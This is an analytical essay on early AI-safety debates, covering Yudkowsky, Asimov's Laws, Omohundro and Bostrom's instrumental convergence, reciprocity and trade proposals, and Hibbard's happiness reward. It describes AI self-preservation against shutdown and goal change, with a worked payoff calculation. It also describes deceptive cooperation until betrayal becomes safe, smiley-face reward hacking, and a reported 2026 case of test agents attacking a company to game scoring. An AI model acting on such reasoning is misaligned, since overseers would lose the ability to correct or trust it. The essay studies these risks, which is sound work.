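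To state the difference more exactly, he pictured all the possible interpretations of a wish as a region of space. Near the centre is a compact group of similar interpretations that satisfy both the letter and the spirit of the wish. Around the edges are scattered ones that satisfy only the letter. He then distinguished two ways of ending up at the edge:

- In a diabolic misreading, the machine's existing tendencies push its choice outwards, away from what the person meant.
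- In a golemic misreading, the machine cannot tell which interpretations the person would find more acceptable, so it picks a more or less random point.

He complained that far too much of the non-technical debate consisted of people proposing carefully worded wishes with endless special clauses, and others asking what would happen if the AI took a phrase to mean something horrible. Adding clauses is a poor remedy in either case, because a djinn will look for another gap in the wording, and a golem will avoid the mistake the clause describes but won't recognize any others.

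Yudkowsky cited people crossing the street as evidence that minds can escape this problem. Nobody worries about misreading their own intention as a plan to pave the street over, or to spend the rest of their life crossing it. A wish that a mind forms for itself comes with the context that gives it sense. He concluded that designers should reproduce in the AI whatever produced their wish, so that human and machine would arrive at the same decisions, an aim he called unity of will. The example shows that a mind can reliably carry out its own intentions, but not that anyone can do the harder task of copying an intention into a very different mind without losing some of the context.

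The word "diabolic" is also ambiguous. The djinn in the stories is malicious, and Yudkowsky dismissed most such speculation about AI as "diabolic fairy tales". But he defined the term only by tendencies the machine already has, which need not involve malice. He noticed this himself, writing that some of the better speculations concerned an AI with an unforeseen tendency that was nothing like a human one. Such a machine could understand a request and still carry it out badly, because its goal differs from what the person meant. Both diabolic and golem failures therefore remain possible in an AI that feels no resentment.

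### Asimov's Laws as engineering limits

Isaac Asimov first set out the Three Laws of Robotics in full in the story "Runaround", published in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. As a plan for benevolent AI, the laws are a few absolute rules in a fixed order of priority, installed by the manufacturer.

Yudkowsky called Asimov's Laws "a blatantly anthropomorphic literary device", and compared using them on an AI to building starships with the warp drive from *Star Trek*. Even if they were feasible, he thought they would be adversarial, because they are meant to control an unfriendly will when the task is to create a Friendly one.

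Asimov's fiction gives this reading some support. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin says that all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior, and that only the First Law keeps a robot obedient. She assumes that the robot has a will before the law constrains it and that it resents the constraint. Yudkowsky cited the same story for a different idea, which he called a pipe dream. In the story, removing the First Law would make the equations that govern a robot's brain unstable, so the laws are part of the brain's physics.

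The laws rest on much weaker assumptions than Calvin's. A robot as selfish as a human would hardly need a Third Law to make it protect itself. This law makes more sense as an instruction to a machine that would otherwise walk off a cliff. In that case, the three laws together are closer to a list of motives for something that has none. Asimov later argued that they describe any good tool, which should be safe to use, do its job, and not break in the process. An engineer can fit a speed limiter to a lorry without believing that the lorry wants to go faster. Similarly, one can defend rules for an AI as limits on what a powerful device may do when something goes wrong, without attributing feelings to it.

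The charge of anthropomorphism therefore applies more to Calvin's explanation of the laws than to the laws themselves. But Yudkowsky's other objections to the laws do not depend on human psychology. He argued that an AI makes its decisions by thinking, and that programmers cannot specify thoughts in the way they specify code. George Orwell's *1984* describes a language in which disloyal thoughts are hard to form, but no real language makes it at all hard to form an unfriendly sentence. Human goodness does not come from limits on language, and he did not expect a special-purpose mechanism in an AI's goal system to guarantee goodness in a machine.

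Yudkowsky's other technical objection concerns AIs that can rewrite themselves. If programmers insert code asserting that the sky is green and ignoring contrary evidence, a young AI will believe it. Once the AI can examine its beliefs and where they came from, it will find the anomaly and correct it. He thought the same would happen to an isolated rule of conduct. To survive repeated rewriting, a feature has to appear in the AI's picture of itself and be justified by the AI's own goals. Otherwise the AI will eventually remove it as a fault or as useless code.

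Designers who insist on such a rule anyway must add inhibitions that stop the AI from removing it, and then more inhibitions to protect those. They must also interrupt the AI whenever it starts a new line of philosophical thought that might lead it to question the rule. Every increase in its ability becomes a threat, so they come to prefer stupid and simple processes. Yudkowsky called this the Adversarial Swamp.

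These objections fit poorly with the image of the open door. If a machine offers no resistance, it is puzzling that a single rule should need so many layers of protection. The explanation must be that the rule conflicts with the machine's other goals, or at least does nothing to advance them. Such a conflict gives the machine a reason to work against its makers even if it feels no resentment. Yudkowsky's best argument against Asimov's Laws therefore depends on a kind of opposition that his remarks on rebellion leave out.

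It also applies only to limits that are part of the machine's mind. The machine cannot remove a power switch or a locked account by reflecting on its own code. Such limits can be useful while the machine is too weak to get round them. Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to end that period, but machines have to go through it first.

Yudkowsky recommended safeguards for this period, provided that the AI agreed to them. He reasoned that a young Friendly AI would want precautions if asked to assess another new and untested AI and, having no bias in its own favour, would want the same ones for itself. A burst of radiation might flip a bit and create a mind that the present AI would regard as unfriendly. His main example of a safeguard was a "flight recorder", which writes a readable version of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI cannot alter, so that any intention to deceive would be on record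 before the AI could act on it. A designer with the adversarial attitude might install the same device, but Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to help build it.

### Resistance without resentment

The most serious objection to treating rebellion as absurd is that a machine will consent to correction only if its goals are already roughly right. If they are wrong, it may resist simply because correction would prevent it from achieving them.

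In *The basic AI drives*, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers take special care, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He also expected almost all such systems to protect their goals from modification. Nobody has to program these "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

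A small calculation shows how the goal produces the resistance. Let V(on) be the value, by the robot's own goal, of continuing to run, and V(off) the value of being switched off. Resistance works with probability p and costs c. Giving in is worth V(off), while resisting is worth

p × V(on) + (1 − p) × V(off) − c,

so resisting pays whenever

p × (V(on) − V(off)) > c.

Suppose the robot values only the number of games it wins. It expects to play 1,000 more and win 60 per cent of them, so V(on) is 600 and V(off) is zero. If resisting takes the time of ten games and has an even chance of working, the robot gives up six expected wins for an expected gain of 300. Resisting would still be worthwhile with a 2 per cent chance of success, and the calculation doesn't depend on how the robot feels about the person trying to switch it off.

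The person then becomes an obstacle. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), an article on Omohundro's website, the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, so it forms a subgoal of stopping the roboticist for good. It becomes a killer because its goal gives no negative weight to murder. Omohundro thought this was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. Yet in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, and screaming at him.

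In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to stay in existence to pursue it, even if it attaches no value to its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

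Bostrom opened the paper with a warning against anthropomorphism, using Yudkowsky's example of the monsters on old magazine covers. He also objected to Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might overcome. Most people have good reason to file their tax returns, whatever else they want, but nobody would call this a drive. A machine would stay switched on for the same kind of reason. Bostrom thus accepted Yudkowsky's account of machine motives and still predicted that machines would resist interference.

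Others have made the charge of anthropomorphism against the instrumental convergence thesis itself. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an article on the website Human Progress, argues that the thesis draws too close an analogy between AI and evolved organisms. It says that properly designed systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control, so they need not develop ambitions to survive or dominate. The objection to the analogy fails because the chess robot's reasoning does not depend on evolutionary history. The point about conditional goals is better. If a system's goal is to play chess only while its operator wants it to, V(off) is no lower than V(on) once the operator reaches for the switch, and the system gains nothing by resisting. But this holds only if the system's actual goal is conditional in this way, and that goal may differ from the one its designers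 intended.

The inequality can fail in other ways. A robot that wants to win one particular game has no reason to preserve itself after winning. A robot confident that an identical machine will carry on its work loses little if it is switched off. If a robot's goal counted injuring a person as a loss of 1,000 wins, c would be far too high for violence to be worthwhile, although the robot would still have a reason to resist in ways that hurt nobody, such as hiding a copy of itself. When p is close to zero, a machine may submit only because resistance is hopeless, and its behaviour will look just like willing obedience until it becomes more capable.

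### What the 2001 argument already contained

Yudkowsky and the Institute knew of this problem seven years before Omohundro's paper. Creating Friendly AI has a short section on "convergent subgoals", which arise under many different supergoals without anyone designing them. Yudkowsky argued that self-preservation is merely a simple way for a typical goal system to ensure that the future contains something effective with the same goals. An AI with identical goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do equally well. He also named exceptions, including goals that nothing can undo once they are achieved and a mind whose supergoal is to end its own existence.

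The Institute's *What is Friendly AI?* describes an AI in a car factory whose absolute supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory decides that it wants red cars, the AI resists the change because red cars are a worse outcome by its present goal. It also resists any attempt to make it more open to correction, because that too might lead to fewer green cars. An infantlike AI would probably not resist with much success, but the example implies that designers have to make an AI correctable before it can defend its goals. The article therefore insists that this effort, though probably small, is not optional.

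The "own goals" whose origin Yudkowsky questioned in 2001 can therefore come from the goal that the programmers gave the AI, without any human instincts. A machine that starts with no opposition to anyone will have a reason to resist people as soon as they try to stop or change it, unless its goal gives it a reason to accept this. The assumption that an AI would start with a will of its own was wrong about why it would resist people, but less wrong about whether it would.

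Yudkowsky concluded that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". He reasoned that a subgoal cannot override the supergoal it serves, so a Friendly AI would not acquire resources in a way that harmed people. This reply is sound if the supergoal is right, but if it is slightly wrong, the AI will regard a correction as damage, and the same logic will protect the error. Yudkowsky recognized this danger and listed preserving current supergoals among the convergent subgoals that designers must avoid. He also expected that after certain malfunctions an AI might no longer want its programmers to correct it and might hide its condition from them.

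His repeated warning that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost" is therefore too strong for the early stages, though it may be true of a superintelligence. People can still stop a weaker machine with a faulty goal, and external limits are most useful when the machine no longer wants to be Friendly. To install them, a designer only has to believe that the goal might be wrong, not that the machine is a resentful slave. Instrumental convergence does not support the proposal to leave the machine free. A chess robot that nobody tries to switch off has no reason to fight over the switch, but it still has uses for other people's computers and electricity.

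### Harm without hatred

The claim in the 2001 argument that has held up best is that a machine can do great harm without ill will. In Yudkowsky's largest example, the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", someone asks an AI to settle a famous open problem in mathematics, and it kills everyone by converting all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem.

He saw two ways this could happen. The AI might not look far enough ahead to notice that the plan kills people. He thought this unlikely, because an AI clever enough to convert the solar system should be clever enough to foresee the consequences, and its programmers would have seen many smaller mistakes of the same type in the laboratory. Or the programmers might have made solving the problem the AI's supergoal. For them it was only a subgoal, and their reasons for wanting it solved included people being alive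 to read the answer. If they gave the AI the goal without those reasons, they would have left out what made it harmless.

In the second case the AI has understood the request and isn't trying to thwart anyone. Yudkowsky said that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead someone to build such a machine. But the underlying mistake is to turn one of the designer's subgoals into the machine's supergoal, and he thought this was among the most common proposals from people worried about control. They see a goal that depends on context as having a loophole, and try to close it by making the goal absolute.

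Harmful behaviour had a similarly mundane motive in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Investigators for the evaluation organisation METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most carried on. They understood more than a golem would, and a motive of this kind doesn't require a djinn's resentment of the people giving the orders.

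## Good treatment in the hope of gratitude

If an engineered machine would not resent bad treatment, it has no obvious reason to be grateful for good treatment. Yet even people who think it silly to expect machines to rebel can be drawn to the hope that machines will repay kindness. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considered the idea that people can make AIs safe only by treating them well, because the AIs will then treat people well in return.

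A machine might do so for several reasons, which people tend to run together:

- Gratitude is the wish to repay a benefit already received, even when repaying it brings no further gain.
- Bargaining is an exchange in which each side gives something in order to keep receiving something.
- Descent is a tie to one's parents or makers, which may hold however well or badly they behaved.

Yudkowsky's general argument is that a machine lacks complex social emotions unless someone puts them in. Gratitude and family feeling look much more like such emotions than bargaining does, since bargaining requires only goals and some foresight.

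### What Good, Moravec and Minsky claimed

Vinge paraphrased Good's Meta-Golden Rule from memory, as the rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. He clearly recalled hearing about the rule in the 1960s but could not find the source, and asked his readers for help. The closest he had found were writings on "metalaw", a set of principles for dealing with extraterrestrials.

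The rule isn't a deal with a future superintelligence, because the good treatment would go to animals and simpler machines, and the superintelligence would have received nothing. Vinge thought that if humans could follow the rule, this might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. But human kindness to animals is weak evidence about machines, since it may depend on emotions that machines don't have. The rule could work as a bargain if every mind had to fear a more powerful one that would judge it by how it had treated weaker minds. Vinge did not suggest this, and it would give the most powerful mind no reason to comply.

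Moravec came closer to promising that machines would look after their makers. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" usurp it. He returned to the family image in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, which introduced his later book *Robot*. Some children can be convinced to care for elderly parents, he wrote, and people could similarly create "tame" superintelligences that could be induced to support humanity for a while. "Convinced" and "induced" don't fit spontaneous gratitude well, and he added that such relationships need advance planning and diligent maintenance.

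Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, had already described how this maintenance might work. He expected fully automated companies to do nearly all productive work by about 2050. Governments would tax them and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Humans would control the companies mainly through politics, since only humans could vote and voters would write the tax laws. The companies would also depend on human customers for most of their income. The companies' software would contain an elaborate version of Asimov's Laws, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with clauses requiring law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws.

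None of this depends on the robots feeling indebted. Moravec pointed out that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, because inherited needs lead the human to resist, but "a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role". He gave the worker castes of social insects as a natural example. Seven years before *Creating Friendly AI*, he had already said that a machine need not have the motives that make people hate servitude. The charge of anthropomorphism therefore doesn't apply well to his pension scheme.

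Moravec used warmer language in *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview with him for *Wired*. He said that an advanced household robot would explain why its owner shouldn't do something "because it loves you", but he had just said that a simpler model would have the owner's interests at heart because of its programming. Platt objected that the rules against outlaw companies were a second set of rules to repair failures of the first, which made the whole system look unstable. Moravec agreed that it was unstable and said that everything would depend on how people created it.

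Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. Some companies would go bankrupt and leave their research divisions running in space, beyond the reach of voters and customers. These divisions would rewrite themselves, and their built-in laws would matter less and less. Moravec thought such machines would still value a reputation for decency, because trustworthy ones would find it easier to trade, and they would have enough memory to keep track of billions of partners. This bargaining would be among machines of similar power. In the 1994 essay he wrote that an entity unable to keep up would probably be "eaten", and that this might routinely happen to humans who stayed on Earth too long before joining the machines.

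Moravec told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long under these conditions. He took consolation in the idea that the machines would be interested in their ancestors, just as people are interested in the origins of life, and could re-create human civilisation as a simulation with little effort. The charge of anthropomorphism is fair here, because Moravec inferred a machine's curiosity from human curiosity. Even if the machines were curious about humans, that would not mean they cared about them, since biologists study the origins of life without feeling any duty to support bacteria.

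The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children" but made no promise about how they would behave. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered the title question with "Yes, but they will be our children". He expected people to replace worn-out parts of their brains with artificial ones until they had become machines themselves, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". The only debt he mentioned was to the past. He wrote that humans owe their minds to all the creatures that took part in evolution, and should make sure that this work does not end in meaningless waste. He left open what the mind-children should know and who should decide their attributes. His claim was only about descent, so the machines could be humanity's heirs without ever doing anything for it.

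None of these proposals relies on gratitude. Yudkowsky did not attribute the view he was answering to anyone in particular. He introduced it only as one of several topics people often raised.

### Alliance and loyalty

Yudkowsky began his reply by conceding that, among approximate equals, returning good treatment is a sensible policy for any intelligent agent. As long as other people have something the agent wants, or are able to hurt it, it has a reason not to annoy them. He said that this was equally true of a Friendly AI, a selfish one, one that wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake, and one whose ultimate goal was to exterminate humanity. Each would discover alliances for itself. An AI's good behaviour towards people who can still help or harm it is therefore very weak evidence of its final goals.

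Human friendship involves more than this. Yudkowsky called it "perseverant", because true friends stay together even when the friendship is not immediately useful. He suggested that evolution might have favoured such loyalty for two reasons. Circumstances change unexpectedly, so people who dropped every friend who was no longer useful would have lost some they needed later. People also prefer loyal allies to fair-weather ones, and can often tell them apart, so real loyalty helps a person attract allies. The friend does not make these calculations, and may be perfectly sincere.

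Like gratitude, the loyalty called perseverant alliance can outlast the advantage of cooperating. Yudkowsky argued that this advantage ends just when people most need the loyalty. He thought a machine would have a practical reason to cooperate while it remained near human intelligence, took part in human commerce, and lacked the physical power to try to wipe humanity out. After that, only perseverant alliance would keep it cooperating. Such loyalty can evolve among social creatures that deceive one another imperfectly, as humans do. Otherwise, no agent arrives at it merely by pursuing other goals, so programmers would have to build it in.

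If programmers knew how to build gratitude into an AI, they could instruct it to be Friendly towards humanity forever if, and only if, people were kind to it while it was weak. They could also instruct it to be Friendly without that condition. Yudkowsky concluded that the conditional version was no easier and added significant risk.

Let f be the chance that the programmers correctly specify what it is to be Friendly, and q the chance that people then meet the condition, as the AI judges it. The unconditional design succeeds with probability f, and the conditional one with probability f × q, which cannot be larger. Under the conditional design, the programmers must also decide whose behaviour counts. A machine that deals with millions of people will certainly meet some who abuse it, and it would be harsh to let them cancel the arrangement for everyone else.

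The weakest point in the argument is the calculation's assumption that f is the same for both designs. Some ways of building an AI might easily produce a tendency to reciprocate but produce unconditional goodwill only with great difficulty. Language models trained on human writing are the obvious case to examine, and researchers have tested them in repeated games. But a tendency to return favours helps only if it persists once the machine no longer needs anything back, and one that is easy to produce may not persist.

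Yudkowsky also worried that reciprocity might work and still give humanity a poor deal. An AI that was allied to humans without being Friendly might "pension us off", giving humanity 1 per cent of the galaxy in exchange for having been its parents and keeping the rest for itself. He admitted that this was a decent payoff, though not the best available. Moravec had proposed a long and comfortable pension as humanity's goal, but Yudkowsky considered something similar a risk, especially if it came with restrictions that destroyed part of humanity's potential.

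He was happy for people to build AIs that were friendly only to those who were friendly in return, as long as Friendly AIs were already in place to protect everyone.

### How much power the weaker side needs

Yudkowsky ended the subsection with a remark by Michael M. Butler, who said that Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* had already shown that stable cooperation depends on rough parity between the players. Neither man gave figures, but a simple example can supply them.

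In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Here, one player is a machine and the other is humanity. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both betray, each gets 1. To the machine, a point in any round is worth 0.9 times as much as a point in the round before. Humanity cooperates until the machine betrays it, then never cooperates again.

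Lasting cooperation is then worth

3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

to the machine. If it betrays humanity now, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14.

A purely selfish machine therefore keeps cooperating. But if humanity becomes too weak to punish it, the machine can take 5 points in every round. Betrayal is then worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, so the same machine betrays.

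More generally, if the machine gets x points in each round after the first betrayal, betrayal is worth 5 + 9x, which exceeds 30 when x is greater than about 2.8. Humanity can therefore deter betrayal even if it is much weaker than the machine, as long as it can keep the machine's score after a betrayal a little below the 3 points per round that cooperation earns. Parity matters more when the machine is less patient. If a point in the next round is worth only 0.6 of a point now, humanity has to keep x below about 1.7.

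These sums leave out how kindly humanity behaved before the current round. A bargaining machine chooses actions only for their predicted consequences, so past kindness affects its choices only if it changes those predictions. Gratitude would have to be an extra value in the machine's goals. Where punishment is impossible, those goals would have to give keeping faith an intrinsic value of more than 2 points a round. Yudkowsky said programmers would have to build in this loyalty.

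The example also shows why a good record may mislead. Suppose that humanity can punish betrayal for only ten more rounds, and that only the machine knows this. The machine will do best by cooperating for nine rounds and betraying in the tenth, when it is too late for punishment. Humanity will have seen nine rounds of apparent friendship. If both sides know which round is the last, humanity will refuse to cooperate in the tenth. The machine then has no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and by the same reasoning neither side cooperates in any earlier round.

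### Trade in place of gratitude

A recent proposal uses this kind of reasoning without appealing to machine feelings. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026, first circulated in 2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should allow advanced AIs to make contracts, hold property and sue for harms done to them. Their proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems at least as smart as humans and at least as able to carry out long-term plans. They do not assume that these systems are conscious.

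Salib and Goldstein start from the fact that AIs are legally property today. Suppose a company owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent. A replacement with an 80 per cent overlap would serve the company better, so it has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram the AI it has. The AI has an incentive to resist, because either step would stop it from achieving its goals. Its resistance provokes stronger efforts to shut it down, perhaps by governments. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best strategy, whatever the other does, is to disempower or destroy the other permanently. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can credibly commit to it.

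*AI Rights for Human Safety* then considers which legal changes might help. It argues that threatening AIs with punishment adds little, since an AI that already expects to be switched off has little more to lose. It also rejects the "wellbeing" approach, which would give AIs basic protections such as a right against arbitrary shutdown. An earlier abstract of the paper said that a right not to be needlessly harmed would have little effect on the danger. The paper's two writers support AI rights, but they think that treating machines well, even without expecting gratitude, would not make people safe.

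One of their reasons is that humans cannot credibly promise to keep honouring such rights as AI improves. The company in the example would be tempted to break its promise every time a better replacement became available. Their other reason is that the prospect of peace depends too heavily on uncertain assumptions about what each side could gain or lose. Both problems arise because these rights are roughly zero-sum, meaning that whatever the AI gains from them, humans lose. Salib and Goldstein add that even people concerned mainly with AI suffering should prefer the private-law rights, since nobody knows for certain what would be good or bad for an AGI.

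Contracts are different because both sides gain. Humans might offer an AI computing power to use for its own goals, and the AI might offer a cure for a deadly cancer. A contract not to attack each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small exchanges, and billions of them would in time create enormous wealth. Each side would then have more to gain from continued trade than from destroying the other. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they compare this with how such rights already reduce risk in dealings with corporations and nation-states.

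The charge of anthropomorphism hardly applies to this argument. The AIs in it have goals that conflict with human goals, can plan, and have at least moderate power. They don't need to feel obliged to anyone, and they resist shutdown because of their goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom described. Yudkowsky himself had said in 2001 that any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover reciprocal alliance. One could object that corporations and states consist of people, whose shared habits and fears may help keep the peace between them. But the comparison only illustrates the argument, and the model could be right without it.

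Yudkowsky's separate point about unequal power is much harder to answer. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some commentators worry human labour will eventually be worth nothing, which would leave people with little to sell. They reply that humans may remain better than AIs at some valuable activities, and that trade can continue even if they don't, because of comparative advantage.

Suppose that in a day a machine can write 100 reports or inspect 10 houses, while a person can write one report or inspect one house. The machine is far better at both, but it could write ten reports in the time it takes to inspect one house. If it gives a person five reports for inspecting a house, it ends up with five more reports than if it had inspected the house itself. The person receives five reports for a day in which they could have written one.

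This example compares trade with no trade, but a powerful machine could also take what people own. In the repeated game, x was the machine's income in each round after it had betrayed humanity. A machine that destroyed its trading partners would lose its house inspectors, which lowers x, but gain the land, energy and computers that people had been using, which raises it. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run returns from trade to be astronomical, so they in effect expect x to stay low. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could soon put those resources to better use than any human supplier will expect x to rise above 2.8. Comparative advantage cannot settle this disagreement, because it guarantees only that some trade is worth more to the machine than none, not that it is worth more than everything humans have.

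The two sides also differ over how long rough equality between humans and AI would last. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to pass through the human level quickly, so he thought an alliance based on advantage could work only for a brief early period. Salib and Goldstein think worthwhile trade may be possible for much longer than many people expect. They list ways a catastrophic conflict could still break out even with private-law rights, and want the law to impose duties on AGIs as well. They regard the rights as a prerequisite for these duties, which makes sense if an AI must have something to lose before a court can threaten to penalize it.

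Courts also need someone to enforce their judgments against a machine stronger than any human. Other AIs might do it if they owned property and wanted contracts kept. Moravec had proposed something similar, in which law-abiding companies band together against outlaws. But machines that want reliable contracts among themselves need not include humans in the system. In Moravec's distant future, the machines trade with one another on the basis of reputation while absorbing the people who fall behind.

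## Built-in love for humans and the exchange with Bill Hibbard

People who bargain with a machine leave its goals as they are and try to make cooperation serve those goals. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted designers to choose the goals themselves, and he called the goal he had in mind love. Yudkowsky criticised the plan in emails in 2003 and 2006 and in print in 2008. He mostly attacked the way the machine would measure happiness, although the word "love" seems to invite the charge of anthropomorphism.

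### Happiness as a reward

In the *Computer Graphics* column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) began by rejecting Asimov's Laws. He wrote that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He worried that a superintelligent machine would act like a lawyer and look for loopholes in the laws that governed it, much like the djinn in Yudkowsky's discussion of wishes.

His alternative came from research on learning. In reinforcement learning, an animal or machine tries things out and repeats whatever brings a reward, so it needs some standard that marks results as good or bad. Hibbard wrote that in humans we call these standards emotions. The one he wanted for machines was a wish for people to be happy and prosper, "which is the emotion we call love". He proposed to build it in three steps:

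1. Engineers train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They fix the result permanently in more complex machines as the reward, which is positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Unconditional love for all humans is then the machine's "primary, innate emotion".
3. The machine learns to predict people's future happiness, much as investors use learning machines to predict prices, and the predictions also serve as rewards. Designers can add predictions of health, wealth and other measures of the quality of life.

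Hibbard saw some of the ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might do things that killed unhappy people. For example, if three people score 8, 6 and −5, their average is 3, but if the third dies, it rises to 7. He therefore took a mother as his model, because she values each of her children and gives most attention where it is needed. He also thought that a machine that wanted human company might force itself on people, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it.

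In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning. He reasoned that the world would change, especially under the influence of intelligent machines, and that a recogniser frozen at the start would be less safe. He proposed two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises as human. The other set learns how to act in the world, and its reward is human happiness as the first set recognises it.

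The revised machine would give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it did not offer people immediate pleasure that led to later misery. It would also count unhappiness more than happiness, and keep counting people after they died, giving them the lowest possible score. If that score is −10, killing the third person in the example lowers the average from 3 to about 1.3 instead of raising it. Hibbard regarded such details as political questions for an informed public to settle.

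### The exchange of 2003

By then Hibbard and Yudkowsky had already argued about the subject on two mailing lists, SL4 and one devoted to artificial general intelligence. Hibbard began it on 9 May 2003. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which uses the Singularity Institute's initials, made four objections to *Creating Friendly AI* and the shorter guidelines based on it:

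- The Institute neglected politics. Companies and governments would own the most powerful machines and give them values such as profit or military power, and only a public movement for regulation could stop them.
- The guidelines did not define words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken", so a wealthy organisation could interpret them to suit itself.
- To find out what Friendliness was, an AI would need to know most humans well enough to separate what they have in common from what is personal to each. Only a superintelligence could do that, and the Institute had not specified the values that would guide the AI until then.
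- The Institute's model of intelligence was Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in. Hibbard thought that reasoning had to grow out of sensory experience and reinforcement learning.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, writing mostly about politics. He thought that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem was people doing it by accident, so anyone fighting over an AI's values was fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He admitted that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete, and that a finished theory would have to refer only to physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it could perform. He was afraid that somebody would get the definitions wrong and the AI would do something its makers didn't expect. He did not object in this reply to giving a machine love or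 emotions.

On 11 May Hibbard replied by comparing AI to human babies, a comparison he repeated at the end of the month. Babies love their mothers, he argued, because of simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As a baby learns, it builds a model of its mother and surroundings, which connects those simple values to a rich set of others. Hibbard expected the same of any truly intelligent AI. It would start with simple measures of human happiness and develop them into a model of what makes people happy over the long term, and its values would then change as human values changed.

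In his message of 29 May, Yudkowsky gave an early version of his best-known objection. He considered a machine whose definition of happiness was based on facial expressions, voices and body language, as taught by experts on human behaviour. A euphoria drug would satisfy that definition, he wrote, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

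Hibbard replied on 30 May that this described a simple loop of stimulus and response and had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, would associate happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom, meaningful work and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He repeated the comparison with babies and added that he himself valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He also said that Yudkowsky's objection would count against any definition of values in terms of observable things, and that guidelines without such definitions left a loophole for people who wanted to evade them.

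The point about definitions is fair, since Yudkowsky had conceded on 10 May that his own theory still lacked them. The comparison with babies is less convincing, because a baby's simple pleasures develop into love in a brain with much inherited structure. Hibbard himself wrote in 2004 that evolution had given human brains biases about the world that make learning more efficient. A machine with the same rewards but a different structure might learn something else from them.

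Hibbard also conflated two ways a simple value can grow richer. A machine rewarded for smiles will learn that friends and good work make people smile, so it will promote both as subgoals, but it will drop them if it finds an easier way to get smiles. A child who comes to love its mother has gained a new supergoal, and still cares about her when someone else supplies the milk. Hibbard's feelings for his wife are of this second kind, because the tape recording of her voice could not replace her.

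### Tanks and smiley faces

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked the mailing lists for comments on his draft chapter about AI and global risk. The chapter quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan as an example of technical failure, in which a program runs as written but does not do what its programmer thinks it does.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about US Army researchers who wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks, and trained the network on half of each set until it gave the right answer every time. It then classified the other 100 photographs perfectly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned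 to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

Yudkowsky then asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by doing useful work for people, so it would pass every test its makers gave it. The failure would appear once the machine had the technology to make the faces, and by then nobody could correct it.

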